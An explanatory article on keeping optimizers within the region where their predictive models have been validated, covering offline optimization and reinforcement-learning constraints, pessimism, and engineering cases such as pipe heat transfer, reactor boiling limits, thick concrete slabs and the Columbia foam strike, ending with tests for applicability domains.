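# Support constraints and trust regions: keeping an optimizer where its model is valid

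## Why keep an optimizer where its model has been checked?

Support constraints, trust regions and validity ranges are rules that limit the search for the best action to regions where there is some reason to trust a model's predictions. A model is any formula, simulator or learned function that predicts the outcome of an action. Engineers call it a surrogate when it replaces something that takes more time or money to evaluate, such as a laboratory experiment. An optimizer is any process, human or automatic, that searches for the action the model scores highest.

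To optimize a design with machine learning, researchers typically collect a set of designs (proteins, say, or materials) with a measured score for each, fit a neural network to the scores by minimizing its average squared error, and then adjust a design step by step in whatever direction raises the network's prediction. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) review this procedure and its main weakness in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*. The steps lead away from the data, into regions where no measurement corrected the network, and the search can end up exploiting the network's mistakes. Kim and colleagues call this objective hacking.

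### A curve and a straight line

A small example shows most of the problem. Suppose the true value of an action x is 10x − x², where x is an amount of fertilizer and the value is a farmer's net gain. The farmer has tried x = 0, which gave 0, and x = 3, which gave 21. The line 7x fits both results exactly.

An optimizer that relies on the line and can choose any x up to 12 picks 12, because a rising line is highest at its far end. It predicts a gain of 84, but the actual gain is 120 − 144 = −24. If the optimizer is limited to the measured range, from 0 to 3, it picks 3, where the predicted and actual gains are both 21. The limit turns the farmer's loss of 24 into a gain of 21, which is still 4 less than the true maximum of 25, at x = 5.

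The line's error is 7x − (10x − x²) = x(x − 3). Between the two measurements the line is too low by at most 2.25. Beyond 3 it is too high, by 10 at x = 5 and by 108 at x = 12. The farmer could have gone as far as x = 7 without doing worse than at 3, but couldn't have known that from the two measurements. They would have been the same if the true value had been 7x everywhere, and then stopping at 3 would have missed a gain of 63.

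### Why a search finds the overestimates

The straight line has the wrong shape, but a search goes wrong even when the estimates have no bias. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment. In one of its examples, quoted on the EA Forum, three alternatives each have a true value of 0, and an analyst estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the analyst who picks it gets 0.

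More options and thinner data make this much worse. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, describe a choice among 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The first succeeds 99% of the time, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. Each of the other 999 succeeds 1% of the time, and the data contain one trial of each. The good action almost certainly failed at least once in its 10,000 trials, so its average reward is just below 1. The probability that at least one of the other 999 actions succeeded in its only trial, giving it a perfect average, is above 99.99%. Picking the highest average therefore nearly always selects an action with an expected reward of 0.01 instead of the one with 0.99. About 990 of the 1,000 averages are within 0.01 of the true values, but the highest average is nearly always one of the ten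 or so that aren't.

Buckman and colleagues prove a general bound on the damage. Write f for the true value, f̂ for the model's prediction, x\* for the truly best action and x̂ for the one with the highest prediction. Then

f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ inf ( [f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] ) + sup ( f̂(x) − f(x) ),

where inf and sup are the smallest and largest values over all permitted actions x. The first term is small as soon as one good action exists that the model doesn't score much too low. The second is small only if the model overrates no permitted action by much, which is a far stricter demand. In the fertilizer example with x up to 12, the first term is 25 − 84 = −59 and the second is 108. They add up to 49, exactly the distance between 25 and −24. Restrict x to the range from 0 to 3 and both terms drop to zero: the optimizer is certain to find the best action in the range. The bound is silent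 about better actions outside it.

More data does not, in general, make the restriction unnecessary. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, studied coverage functions, which measure how much of a target a chosen collection of sets covers. An algorithm can learn such a function to high accuracy from random samples, and if it can query the value of any collection, it can find one that is nearly two-thirds optimal. But no algorithm that sees only a realistic (polynomial) number of random samples can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum. The proof uses functions in which a group of good sets is hidden among bad ones. Good and bad sets look identical in small sampled collections, and large ones almost always include other sets that mask the difference. The samples are therefore enough to predict typical values well, but they carry no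 information about which sets are good.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases, and Balkanski and colleagues also give classes of functions for which samples are enough. But the difficulty also affects functions that are usually easy to optimize. In *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a similar impossibility result for convex functions, which have no misleading local dips. They then prove that, for several standard algorithms, it is enough for the model to be accurate along the path the optimizer takes. One can try to meet that condition by improving the model wherever the optimizer goes, or by keeping the optimizer where the model is already accurate. Support constraints and related methods take the second approach.

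### Regions and distances

To restrict a search, we have to say where the model is good. In *Validation*, Roy and Oberkampf (2012) distinguish the conditions under which people have compared a simulation with experiments from the conditions under which they want to use it. The two usually differ, because experiments over the whole range of use would cost too much. Engineers call the first set the validation domain. In *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain* (2023), an interview for the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, Oberkampf insists that the term means only that the model's accuracy there is known, whether good or bad. Restricting a search also requires that the accuracy be good enough, so from here on the validated domain means the set of inputs on which the model's predictions have been checked against reality and found accurate enough. The application domain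 is the set of inputs on which the model is used. In the fertilizer example, the validated domain is the range from 0 to 3, provided that an error of 2.25 is tolerable. The unrestricted optimizer extended the application domain to 12.

A model can perform well on average over a range and still perform badly in part of it. Kaizer (2015) planted an unsafe subregion in a model of the kind used for nuclear reactor safety, and the usual assessment methods failed to find it.

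When the data come from a random process, the natural region is the support, the set of inputs or actions that the process gives a nonzero probability. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the process is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy that produced a recorded dataset is called the behavior policy. Because finite data give almost no information about very rare actions, *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) forbids any action whose probability under the behavior policy is below a small threshold ε. Data exist near any point within the support, but the model may not have been checked for accuracy there.

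*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) distinguishes support constraints from distribution constraints. A support constraint forbids actions outside the data's support but doesn't limit how often the policy takes the others. A distribution constraint keeps the policy's action frequencies close to those in the data. If recorded drivers turned left 95% of the time and right 5%, a support constraint would allow a policy that always turns right, but a tight distribution constraint would not.

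Closeness of frequencies needs a measure. The most common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new policy P from a reference policy Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) ln( P(a) / Q(a) ),

summed over the actions a. Suppose Q chooses between two actions, A and B, with probability 0.5 each, and P chooses A with 0.9 and B with 0.1. Then the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. Swapping P and Q gives 0.511, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

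If Q never chooses B, the second term becomes 0.1 ln(0.1/0), which is infinite, and it would be infinite for any nonzero probability of B under P. A finite cap on KL divergence therefore also keeps P inside Q's support. Dropping an action that Q does use adds only a finite amount of divergence (ln 2, or 0.693, if P never chooses B in the first example). But the divergence can be small even when P often chooses an action that Q almost never does. If Q chooses B once in a million times, a policy that chooses it 10% of the time has a divergence of only about 1.06.

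Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the 0.9/0.1 policy and the even one, it is 0.4. It never exceeds 1, so it can't impose an infinite penalty for leaving the support. Shifting 10% of the probability to an action outside the support counts the same as shifting 10% to a familiar one. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation.

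### Hard limits, penalties and pessimism

With a hard limit, the optimizer maximizes f̂(x) only over the permitted region, as when the farmer stays at or below 3. For policies, the limit can be a cap on KL divergence.

A penalty leaves every action available but subtracts more from an action's score the farther it is from the data, so a large enough predicted gain can always outweigh a weak penalty. Beyond x = 3, the farmer could maximize 7x − w(x − 3)², with the weight w chosen in advance. This is highest at x = 3 + 7/(2w). A weight of 1.75 happens to lead to the true optimum at 5, while a weight of 0.5 leads to 10, where the true gain is 0.

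Pessimism scores each action by a lower confidence bound on its value, so that poorly known actions look bad because they are poorly known. In the thousand-action problem, a standard bound that fails at most once in a million times subtracts about 0.03 from an average over 10,000 trials and about 2.6 from a single trial. The good action keeps a score of 0.96, and every other action drops below zero. For the farmer, two measurements alone give no bound. But suppose the farmer knows from elsewhere that the slope of the curve changes by at most 2 for each unit of x. The line's error is then at most x(x − 3) beyond 3, the lower bound is 7x − x(x − 3) = 10x − x², and the optimizer picks 5. More caution than necessary costs a little, and a bound that is too confident costs a lot:

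| Rule | Chosen x | Predicted by the line | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 12 | 84 | −24 |
| Hard limit at 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 |
| Penalty, weight 1.75 | 5 | 35 | 25 |
| Penalty, weight 0.5 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| Pessimism, slope changes by at most 2 | 5 | 35 | 25 |
| Pessimism, at most 4 (too cautious) | 3.25 | 22.75 | 21.9 |
| Pessimism, at most 1 (false) | 8.5 | 59.5 | 12.75 |

Buckman and colleagues show that a penalty for departing from the behavior policy is a crude form of pessimism that ignores how much data each action has. As a result, it may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Pessimism is useful only if it lowers some scores more than others, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the choice unchanged.

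All of these rules can use a fixed region or a moving one. With a fixed dataset, the region stays where the data are, and the optimizer produces one final answer from it. A trust region is a neighborhood of the current solution, so it moves with each step. The farmer might allow a step of 2, try x = 5, measure 25 and fit a new line before going further. A moving region can travel far over many steps, but each step needs new information, which someone working from old records does not have.

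A safety proof for an AI system also depends on where its model is valid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes to equip AI systems with a world model that describes how their outputs affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof applies to the real world only where the world model is right, so the paper requires the model to represent its own domain of applicability. If the model may be wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps, a proof that spans 1,000 steps guarantees safety in the real world with a probability of only about 0.37.

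## How do engineers state where a model is valid, and what happens beyond that range?

Engineers usually state where a model is valid by printing a range for each input beside the formula. These ranges vary widely in how much measurement supports them and how strictly people enforce them.

### Heat transfer in pipes

To size a boiler or a radiator, a designer needs to know how fast heat passes between a pipe's wall and the fluid inside. The usual formulas predict one dimensionless number, the Nusselt number (Nu), from two others, the Reynolds number (Re) and the Prandtl number (Pr). Nu is the ratio of the heat that actually passes to what conduction alone would carry. Re is the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the fluid. Flow in a pipe is smooth below an Re of about 2,300 and becomes turbulent at higher values. Pr is the ratio of how fast momentum spreads through the fluid to how fast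 heat does. It is about 7 for water at room temperature and can reach the hundreds for oils.

Dittus and Boelter fitted the best-known formula to their own and earlier experiments:

Nu = 0.023 Re^0.8 Pr^n,

with n = 0.4 for heating the fluid and 0.3 for cooling it. Meyer, Everts and colleagues, in *Heat transfer coefficients of laminar, transitional, quasi-turbulent and turbulent flow* (2019), give its range as Re from 3,000 to 1 million and Pr from 0.7 to 120. A later formula by Gnielinski is more elaborate:

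Nu = (f/8)(Re − 1000) Pr / [1 + 12.7 √(f/8) (Pr^(2/3) − 1)] × [1 + (D/L)^(2/3)] × K,

where f is the pipe's friction factor, D and L are its diameter and length, and K corrects for the temperature difference between wall and fluid. Its printed range is Re from 2,300 to 1 million and Pr from 0.6 to 100,000.

The same formula can appear with different ranges of validity. Gnielinski later raised the lower limit on the Reynolds number (Re) from 2,300 to 4,000 and proposed interpolating in between. Colburn published a formula almost identical to Dittus and Boelter's but started its range at Re = 10,000. At lower values he had seen heat transfer drop below the formula's trend, so he offered a chart for that region.

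For water with Pr = 7, heated in a long smooth pipe, the Dittus–Boelter and Gnielinski formulas both give a Nusselt number of about 79 at Re = 10,000. At Re = 3,000, which is inside the original printed range of both, Dittus–Boelter gives 30 and Gnielinski gives 22. An optimizer that uses the Dittus–Boelter formula and reduces the flow to save pumping power moves toward the low end of the range, where the formula probably overstates the heat transfer.

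Meyer and colleagues went back to the experiments behind the formulas. The highest Reynolds number they could trace was 401,600, and the highest Prandtl number in turbulent flow was 276. The stated range for Petukhov's formula, on which Gnielinski built, extends to a Reynolds number of 5 million, about 12 times the highest in the data. The range for Gnielinski's own formula extends to a Prandtl number of 100,000, about 360 times the highest in the data. Experimenters had tried more viscous fluids, but many of those measurements were of laminar flow because it takes very high pressure to pump such fluids fast enough to make them turbulent.

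Part of each range is therefore extrapolation, though it has some theoretical support because Petukhov based the form of his equation on an analysis of turbulent flow as well as on data. Meyer and colleagues couldn't obtain some of the older sources, so a few measurements at more extreme conditions may exist. But a designer who reads only the printed limits can't tell which part of the range the measurements cover.

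A formula's stated range also doesn't show how accurate the formula is inside it. Gnielinski's formula matched nearly 90% of about 800 measurements to within 20%, but it was off by as much as 50% on some of the rest. Meyer and colleagues fitted a new formula to 1,180 of their own measurements, with Pr between 3 and 10 and Re up to 220,800. Its average error was below 5% on those measurements and 14% on other laboratories' data, which covered Pr from 0.47 to 276 and Re up to 401,600. Some of the increase may come from the older experiments, most of which date from 1922 to 1936, when journals didn't require error estimates.

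### Boiling in nuclear reactors

In a nuclear reactor, an error of this kind can damage the fuel. Water cools the fuel rods, and some boiling helps because bubbles carry heat away efficiently. But above a certain rate of heating per unit of surface, called the critical heat flux, vapor keeps the water off the rod. The fuel keeps producing heat, so the rod's surface gets hotter until heat escapes as fast as the fuel produces it. By then the surface may have weakened or melted.

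The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed models of the critical heat flux since its founding in 1975. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019) summarizes what its staff look for. The document describes the staff's experience and has no regulatory force. In August 2025 the NRC still listed it as a draft for comment.

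The safety rule uses a ratio: the predicted critical heat flux divided by the actual heat flux, taken at the place where the ratio is lowest. With a perfect model, any ratio above 1 would be safe. To allow for the model's error, analysts divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one for each validation experiment. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these ratios they compute

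l = μ − kσ and limit = 1/l + b.

The factor k depends on the number of experiments. It is large enough that, in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the whole set of experiments, at least 95% of all possible ratios would lie above l. Engineers call this a 95/95 limit. The term b is an extra margin, often from rounding up. Suppose 100 experiments give a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Then k is 1.93, l is 0.846, and the limit is 1.18, which an analyst might round up to 1.19. The heat flux must then stay below 84% of the predicted critical value everywhere in the reactor.

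Since l is a lower confidence bound, this is a form of pessimism. But the margin is the same for every operating condition, so it doesn't make a poorly tested condition look worse than a well-tested one. It also relies on the validation errors being representative of the errors in actual use. Both limitations are reasons to control where the model is used.

Engineers usually state where a model is valid by giving a minimum and maximum for each input, such as pressure, flow rate and the proportion of steam. With two inputs the permitted region is a rectangle, and with six it is a six-dimensional box. A computer can check instantly whether a point lies inside, but the data rarely fill the box. If the experimenters measured low pressures only at low flow and high pressures only at high flow, the box still includes the corner with low pressure and high flow, where they measured nothing. Kaizer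 and colleagues, who call the box itself the application domain, report that one engineer used the term "hyper-jelly bean" for the region that analysts really expect to use.

Some empty regions are harmless. For example, many models predict a critical heat flux of zero for still water, which is known to be too low because still water can carry away a good deal of heat. In other empty regions, a model may be accurate by luck or predict something impossible, such as a negative heat flux. The people who built the model tend to know where these regions are, but a new user doesn't, and the software gives no warning because these points are inside the box.

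NRC reviewers therefore usually ask for plots of every pair of inputs that show both the data and the conditions expected in the plant. Six inputs need 15 plots. Kaizer and colleagues knew of no way to examine all the inputs at once (the next section describes some geometric tests). They also had no numerical standard for how dense the data should be. Reviewers instead compare the density with that of the data for models they approved earlier. If a plant has to operate in a thinly tested region, the analyst can add extra margin there.

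The staff are stricter about use outside the validated range. They most often accept software that marks such use as an error and, in some cases, stops the simulation at once. A warning is less acceptable because a user may not see how serious it is. Relying on an analyst to check the output is worse still if there are more than a few simulations. The staff also treat the validation as specific to the software around the model. If a developer changes the formulas that supply the local flow conditions, someone has to recalculate the errors from the old experiments.

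Good coverage doesn't guarantee equal accuracy everywhere. The usual checks missed the unsafe subregion that Kaizer planted because they plot errors against one input at a time. If a model is wrong only at a particular combination of pressure and flow, the few bad points are easy to miss in each plot among good ones with the same pressure or flow. Kaizer's method examines up to three inputs together and applies a statistical test to any suspicious cluster. NRC reviewers have since used it on real submissions, and Kaizer and colleagues write that it revealed several such subregions, which required more analysis or testing. They add that when it finds none, a reviewer with limited data can say only that no obvious bad region has turned up.

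Searching for better designs makes hidden regions more dangerous. Even when a 95/95 limit holds, up to 5% of the ratios can fall below l. If those cases are scattered at random, a reactor will seldom encounter one. But if they cluster in a region where the model overestimates the critical heat flux, an optimizer looking for the fuel design with the highest permitted power will tend to pick a design from that region, and the 5% will no longer describe that design's risk.

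### Shear in thick concrete

A formula can also leave its validated domain through an input for which nobody printed a limit. The American Concrete Institute's building code, ACI 318, contains a formula for the shear strength of concrete members, the load at which one part of a beam or slab slides past another along a diagonal crack. For members without stirrups, the vertical steel bars that hold such cracks together, the 2014 edition gave

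V_c = (1.9 √f′c + 2500 ρVd/M) b d

in US units. Here f′c is the compressive strength of the concrete, ρ the proportion of lengthwise steel, V and M the shear force and bending moment, b the width, and d the effective depth, measured from the compressed face to the steel. The code caps √f′c at 100, which corresponds to a strength of 10,000 pounds per square inch (69 megapascals), unless a beam has a minimum amount of stirrups. The reason is a shortage of tests on stronger concrete. The formula had no similar limit on depth. For members of the same proportions, it makes strength per unit of cross-section the same at any size.

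The formula dates from 1963 and was based on specimens with an average effective depth of only 340 millimeters. Builders now pour foundations more than five meters thick. *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) describes a University of Toronto test of a slab strip four meters thick, with a span of 19 meters. The 2014 code predicted that the part without stirrups would fail under a load of 2,615 kilonewtons, but it failed at 685 kilonewtons.

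The strip was the largest in a series of similar specimens from the same laboratory. The table gives the measured strength of six of them, all without stirrups, as a fraction of the strengths predicted by the American and Canadian codes. Values below 1 mean the prediction was unsafe.

| Effective depth (mm) | Measured / ACI 318-14 | Measured / Canadian code |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 450 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
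| 925 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 1,400 | 0.61 | 1.09 |
| 1,890 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 3,840 | 0.38 | 1.01 |

The American formula works well near the depths in the original database but gets steadily worse beyond them, which the small tests could not have shown. It gets worse because cracks in a thicker slab are farther apart and therefore wider, and the rough faces of a wide crack can't pass as much force to each other. The Canadian formula comes from a theory of this mechanism, and it predicted 675 kilonewtons for the big strip. Collins helped to develop that theory, so he and his coauthors weren't neutral between the two codes, but the gap between 675 and 2,615 kilonewtons is too large to leave much room for interpretation.

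Expertise didn't make up for the missing data. Before the test, Collins and colleagues held a contest in which academics and practicing engineers submitted 66 predictions, and half of these were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high. The slab also gave little warning, sagging only about a centimeter by the time it reached its highest load. The 2019 edition of ACI 318 added a size effect and would have predicted 394 kilonewtons, which is safe but more than 40% below the real strength.

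A limit on one input helps little when the error comes from another, as the cap on concrete strength shows. Collins and colleagues list three specimens with an effective depth of 1.4 meters and no stirrups. Two were made of ordinary concrete, with a strength of about 39 megapascals, and carried 265 and 243 kilonewtons of shear. The third was made of concrete nearly twice as strong and carried 240 kilonewtons, 41% of the predicted load. The cap would have lowered that prediction by only about 3%.

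A designer whose slab is too thick for the formula can add stirrups, which suppress the size effect and bring the slab much closer to the conditions the formula describes. In the five specimens with roughly the minimum amount of stirrups, at depths of up to 3.84 meters, the measured strength was 0.73 to 1.04 times the 2014 prediction. The low end of that range is still unsafe, because the member is weaker than predicted.

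ACI 318 also has a procedure for designs that it doesn't cover. The designer may present analysis and test results to the local building official, or to a board of examiners appointed by the official, and the board can require more tests and set rules for the design. So an engineer can't build outside the code's scope by relying on the formula alone, but may be able to with new evidence. That evidence can be expensive. *Shear brilliance*, a University of Toronto article about the big test, points out that the size effect limits the use of scale models, because slabs of different sizes behave differently. Collins and colleagues therefore had to build a four-meter slab to learn how one fails.

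### The foam strike on Columbia

On January 16, 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On February 1 the shuttle broke up during re-entry, and all seven crew members died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the foam had made a hole in the front edge of the wing, and that hot air entered through the hole and melted the structure.

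While the shuttle was in orbit, a team of engineers from NASA and its contractors had tried to estimate the damage. They used a formula called Crater for the tiles that protect the shuttle's underside. Engineers had adapted it to these tiles between 1979 and 1985 from a 1966 equation for the impact of tiny meteoroids on Apollo spacecraft. They had compared it with tests in which small pieces of ice and foam hit single tiles. Nobody had tested larger pieces, because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle.

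| Quantity | Validated for Crater | Columbia's foam, as estimated in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1–3 | 2.4 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1–20 | 3.3 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4–2.0 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam's volume was 400 times that of the largest test piece, so at equal speed and density it hit with 400 times the energy. It looked less unusual when each input was checked separately. Its speed, density and proportions were all within the limits, and its diameter was three times the maximum.

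Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile itself, which would have exposed the aluminum underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers didn't accept this prediction because Crater had always overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces, and it didn't include a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. They concluded that the foam had stopped at that layer. The board notes that they had neither theory nor experiments to support this conclusion for a piece of that size.

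The team used a similar formula for the front edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon panels. Earlier engineers had checked this formula in 1984 against small cylinders of ice, and it predicted that anything hitting at more than 15 degrees would go through. One of the 15 possible impacts the team considered was on the front edge, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that foam wouldn't penetrate at angles of up to 21 degrees. Some of them were uneasy about this, but they did no further analysis of the panels. The foam had in fact hit one of these panels, so the accident didn't test Crater's prediction for the tiles. The extrapolation from ice to foam proved wrong.

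In both cases the engineers used the formula far outside its range, got an alarming answer, and then reduced it by a correction that they also carried over from elsewhere. The board accepts Crater's reputation for erring on the safe side only within the validated limits, and writes that the formula's precision beyond them is unknown.

A model is conservative when its errors fall on the safe side, and tests can show this only within the range they cover. The farmer's straight line in the previous section is conservative between 0 and 3 and nowhere beyond. The American concrete formula underestimated the strength of a slab 110 millimeters deep by a sixth and overestimated that of the thickest one by a factor of nearly four. In both cases, someone who had studied only the errors inside the range would have found them all on the safe side and felt most confident just before the model stopped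 being conservative.

Engineers can assume that a model stays conservative beyond its data only if they have a reason that still holds there. Kaizer and colleagues give such a reason for still water, which is known to remove more heat than the models predict. The argument that foam is lighter than ice is similar, but it holds only for pieces of equal size. Columbia's foam had less than a twentieth of the density of ice but more than 500 times the volume of the ice cylinders, so it weighed about 22 times as much as they did.

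The engineers knew that they were outside the range. At a briefing on January 24 they stressed that they were using Crater on a piece they then estimated to be 640 times larger than those in the database. An hour later a manager passed on the result to the team in charge of the mission. He called Crater the official evaluation tool and said there was a lot of uncertainty about the foam's size, the place of the impact and the angle, but in the transcript he doesn't mention that the formula had never been tested on anything nearly so large. The official minutes left out the foam strike. A critical heat flux code that stops when an input leaves the permitted range prevents this kind of omission, because it produces no result that someone could pass on without the warning.

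More general impact simulations could handle larger objects, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because checking them against data would have taken time, whereas Crater gave results quickly. The engineers also wanted photographs of the wing from orbit, to replace part of the calculation with an observation. NASA staff requested such images three times, but managers didn't pursue the requests. According to the board, the engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual rule is to require proof that it is safe. Outside a model's validated domain, the outcome depends largely on who has the burden of proof, because the model's results can't prove either safety or danger.

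### Standards for learned models

Machine-learned models now do many of the same jobs as these formulas, but the standards for them are still at an early stage. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that the use of scientific machine learning has outpaced good modeling practice. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which publishes standards for checking simulations, has a subcommittee on learned models, VVUQ 70, chaired by Joshua Kaizer of the NRC.

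*Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* (Kaizer, 2025) proposes a way to judge machine-learned models that predict physical quantities. Kaizer argues that most existing frameworks are lists of past errors and may miss a kind of error that nobody has met yet. His framework starts from axioms, which are statements that must be true of any credible model, and the assessor checks whether each can reasonably be shown to hold. The framework makes no basic distinction between learned and physics-based models. It treats a physics-based model as a special case in which people know more than the current data reveal.

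Of the older examples, the Canadian concrete formula held at four meters because it is based on knowledge of how cracks transmit force. The American concrete formula included no such knowledge about size, and it failed. Petukhov's analysis gives some support for using his formula beyond the traced data. There is no comparable reason to trust a model beyond its data if it learned everything from that data.

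The subcommittee was still working in May 2026. The program for that month's symposium (ASME, 2026) includes the release of a finished guide on models in manufacturing. For machine learning, it lists a committee meeting and a session of research talks, including one on steps toward certifying learned models and one on testing a learned model of the critical heat flux.

Learned models also make it harder to say where the data end. For a formula with six inputs, reviewers at the NRC can look through 15 plots, one for each pair of inputs. A network with 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 plots, and each would still show only two inputs.

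## How can one tell whether a point lies within the data when there are many inputs?

When there are too many inputs to plot, a computer can test whether a new point lies among the data. The common tests differ mainly in the shape of the region they allow, and so in which untested points they accept.

### The tests

Suppose a process has two inputs, pressure and flow, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The experimenters mostly raised them together, so their correlation is 0.9. At point A, both inputs are 1.5. At point B, pressure is 1.5 and flow is −1.5, a combination far from anything in the data.

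The simplest test is the box from the previous section, which sets a separate range for each input. It accepts both A and B. Analysts sometimes first use principal component analysis to align the axes with the directions in which the data vary most. The box then fits a tilted cloud of points and excludes B, but it still includes any hole inside the cloud.

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the data. In two dimensions, its outline is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point is inside if it is a weighted average of data points, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Linear programming, a standard method for problems with linear conditions, can check this for a single point. Restricting an optimizer to the hull adds variables and conditions to the problem, which requires a lot of computation when there are many data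 points, as *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) notes. The hull excludes B, but it fills in every hole, gap and dent in the data, and one stray measurement can stretch it a long way.

Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean of the data, counted in standard deviations and corrected for correlation:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean and S the covariance matrix, which records how the inputs vary together. In ordinary distance, A and B are both 2.1 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6.7.

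Leverage, a measure from regression, is almost the same quantity. It is defined as h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where each row of X holds the inputs of one data point. Its average over the data is p/n for a model with p parameters and n data points, and a common rule is to reject any point with more than three times that. With 100 data points and three parameters, the limit is 0.09. A has a leverage of about 0.03 and B about 0.46. Both measures take little compute, but the region they accept is always an ellipsoid around the mean. If the data form a ring, the empty center gets the best possible score on both.

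A boundary based on distance to the nearest data points can follow data of any shape. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, averaged the distance to the five nearest data points and rejected a new point if its average was larger than that of 95% of the data points. This method requires keeping all the data and comparing each new point with them. The result also depends on units, because a length counts a thousand times as much in millimeters as in meters unless someone rescales the inputs.

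A density estimate puts a small bell-shaped bump on every data point, adds up their heights, and rejects points where the total is low. This too can find holes and dents, provided the bumps are neither so narrow that they break the region into islands nor so wide that they fill the holes. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024) tried the method on models of material properties. Test cases with low density generally had large errors, and the models' uncertainty estimates were also inaccurate there.

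A one-class support vector machine (SVM) uses the same bumps but keeps only those that it needs to draw a boundary. It accepts x if

Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ.

Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ so that at most a preset fraction ν of the data falls outside the boundary. Most weights are zero. The data points with nonzero weights, called support vectors, lie on or outside the boundary, and only they are needed to test new points. A large γ makes the bumps narrow, so the boundary closely follows individual points, while a small γ gives a smooth, rounded region. Choosing γ automatically is difficult.

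An isolation forest builds many trees, each by picking a random input and a random value between that input's lowest and highest, splitting the data there, and repeating until each point is alone. Points in sparse areas end up alone after few splits, so a point's score is based on its average number of splits across the trees. The method is fast and needs no distance measure, but every split is parallel to an axis, so the regions are made of boxes. Because no split falls outside the range of the data, moving a point farther beyond the edge doesn't change its score.

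Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared several of these tests on 47 tables of data with known anomalies. They measured AUROC, the probability that a test ranks a random normal record above a random anomalous one, so guessing scores 0.5. The isolation forest averaged 0.80, a nearest-neighbor method called the local outlier factor 0.82, and the one-class SVM only 0.66. Each method had to use the same settings on all 47 tables, which probably hurt the one-class SVM because it depends so much on γ. These scores are only indirect evidence about restricting an optimizer, because an unusual record isn't the same as a point where a model is wrong.

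### Eight shapes and a sulfur plant

Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, tested the hull and the one-class SVM as constraints in optimization. They made eight two-dimensional datasets of different shapes, each with some noise at the edges, and trained a small neural network on each to imitate a known function with several peaks and valleys. They then searched for the network's lowest prediction, first within the hull and then within the SVM's boundary, and compared the prediction at each of the two points with the function's true value there.

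| Shape of the data | Error at the chosen point, hull | Error at the chosen point, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the banana case, the optimizer went to the empty space inside the curve, where the network predicted −5.2 but the true value is about +3.3. The first box has no hole or dent, but noisy points at its edge stretched the hull into an area with little data.

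In three cases the errors were about equal, and in two of these the SVM made the result worse. In the second box, the best predicted value was −4.2 when the search was limited to the hull and −3.8 when it was limited to the SVM's tighter boundary. Both predictions were accurate to 0.05, so the SVM had excluded a point that was in fact better.

To choose between the two limits, Schweidtmann and colleagues used persistent homology, a way to find holes and separate clusters in data with too many dimensions to plot. The method in effect grows a disk around each data point. As the disks meet, points join into clusters, and a ring of points encloses a hole that later fills in. Gaps and holes that last over a wide range of disk sizes are probably real features of the data, and brief ones are probably noise.

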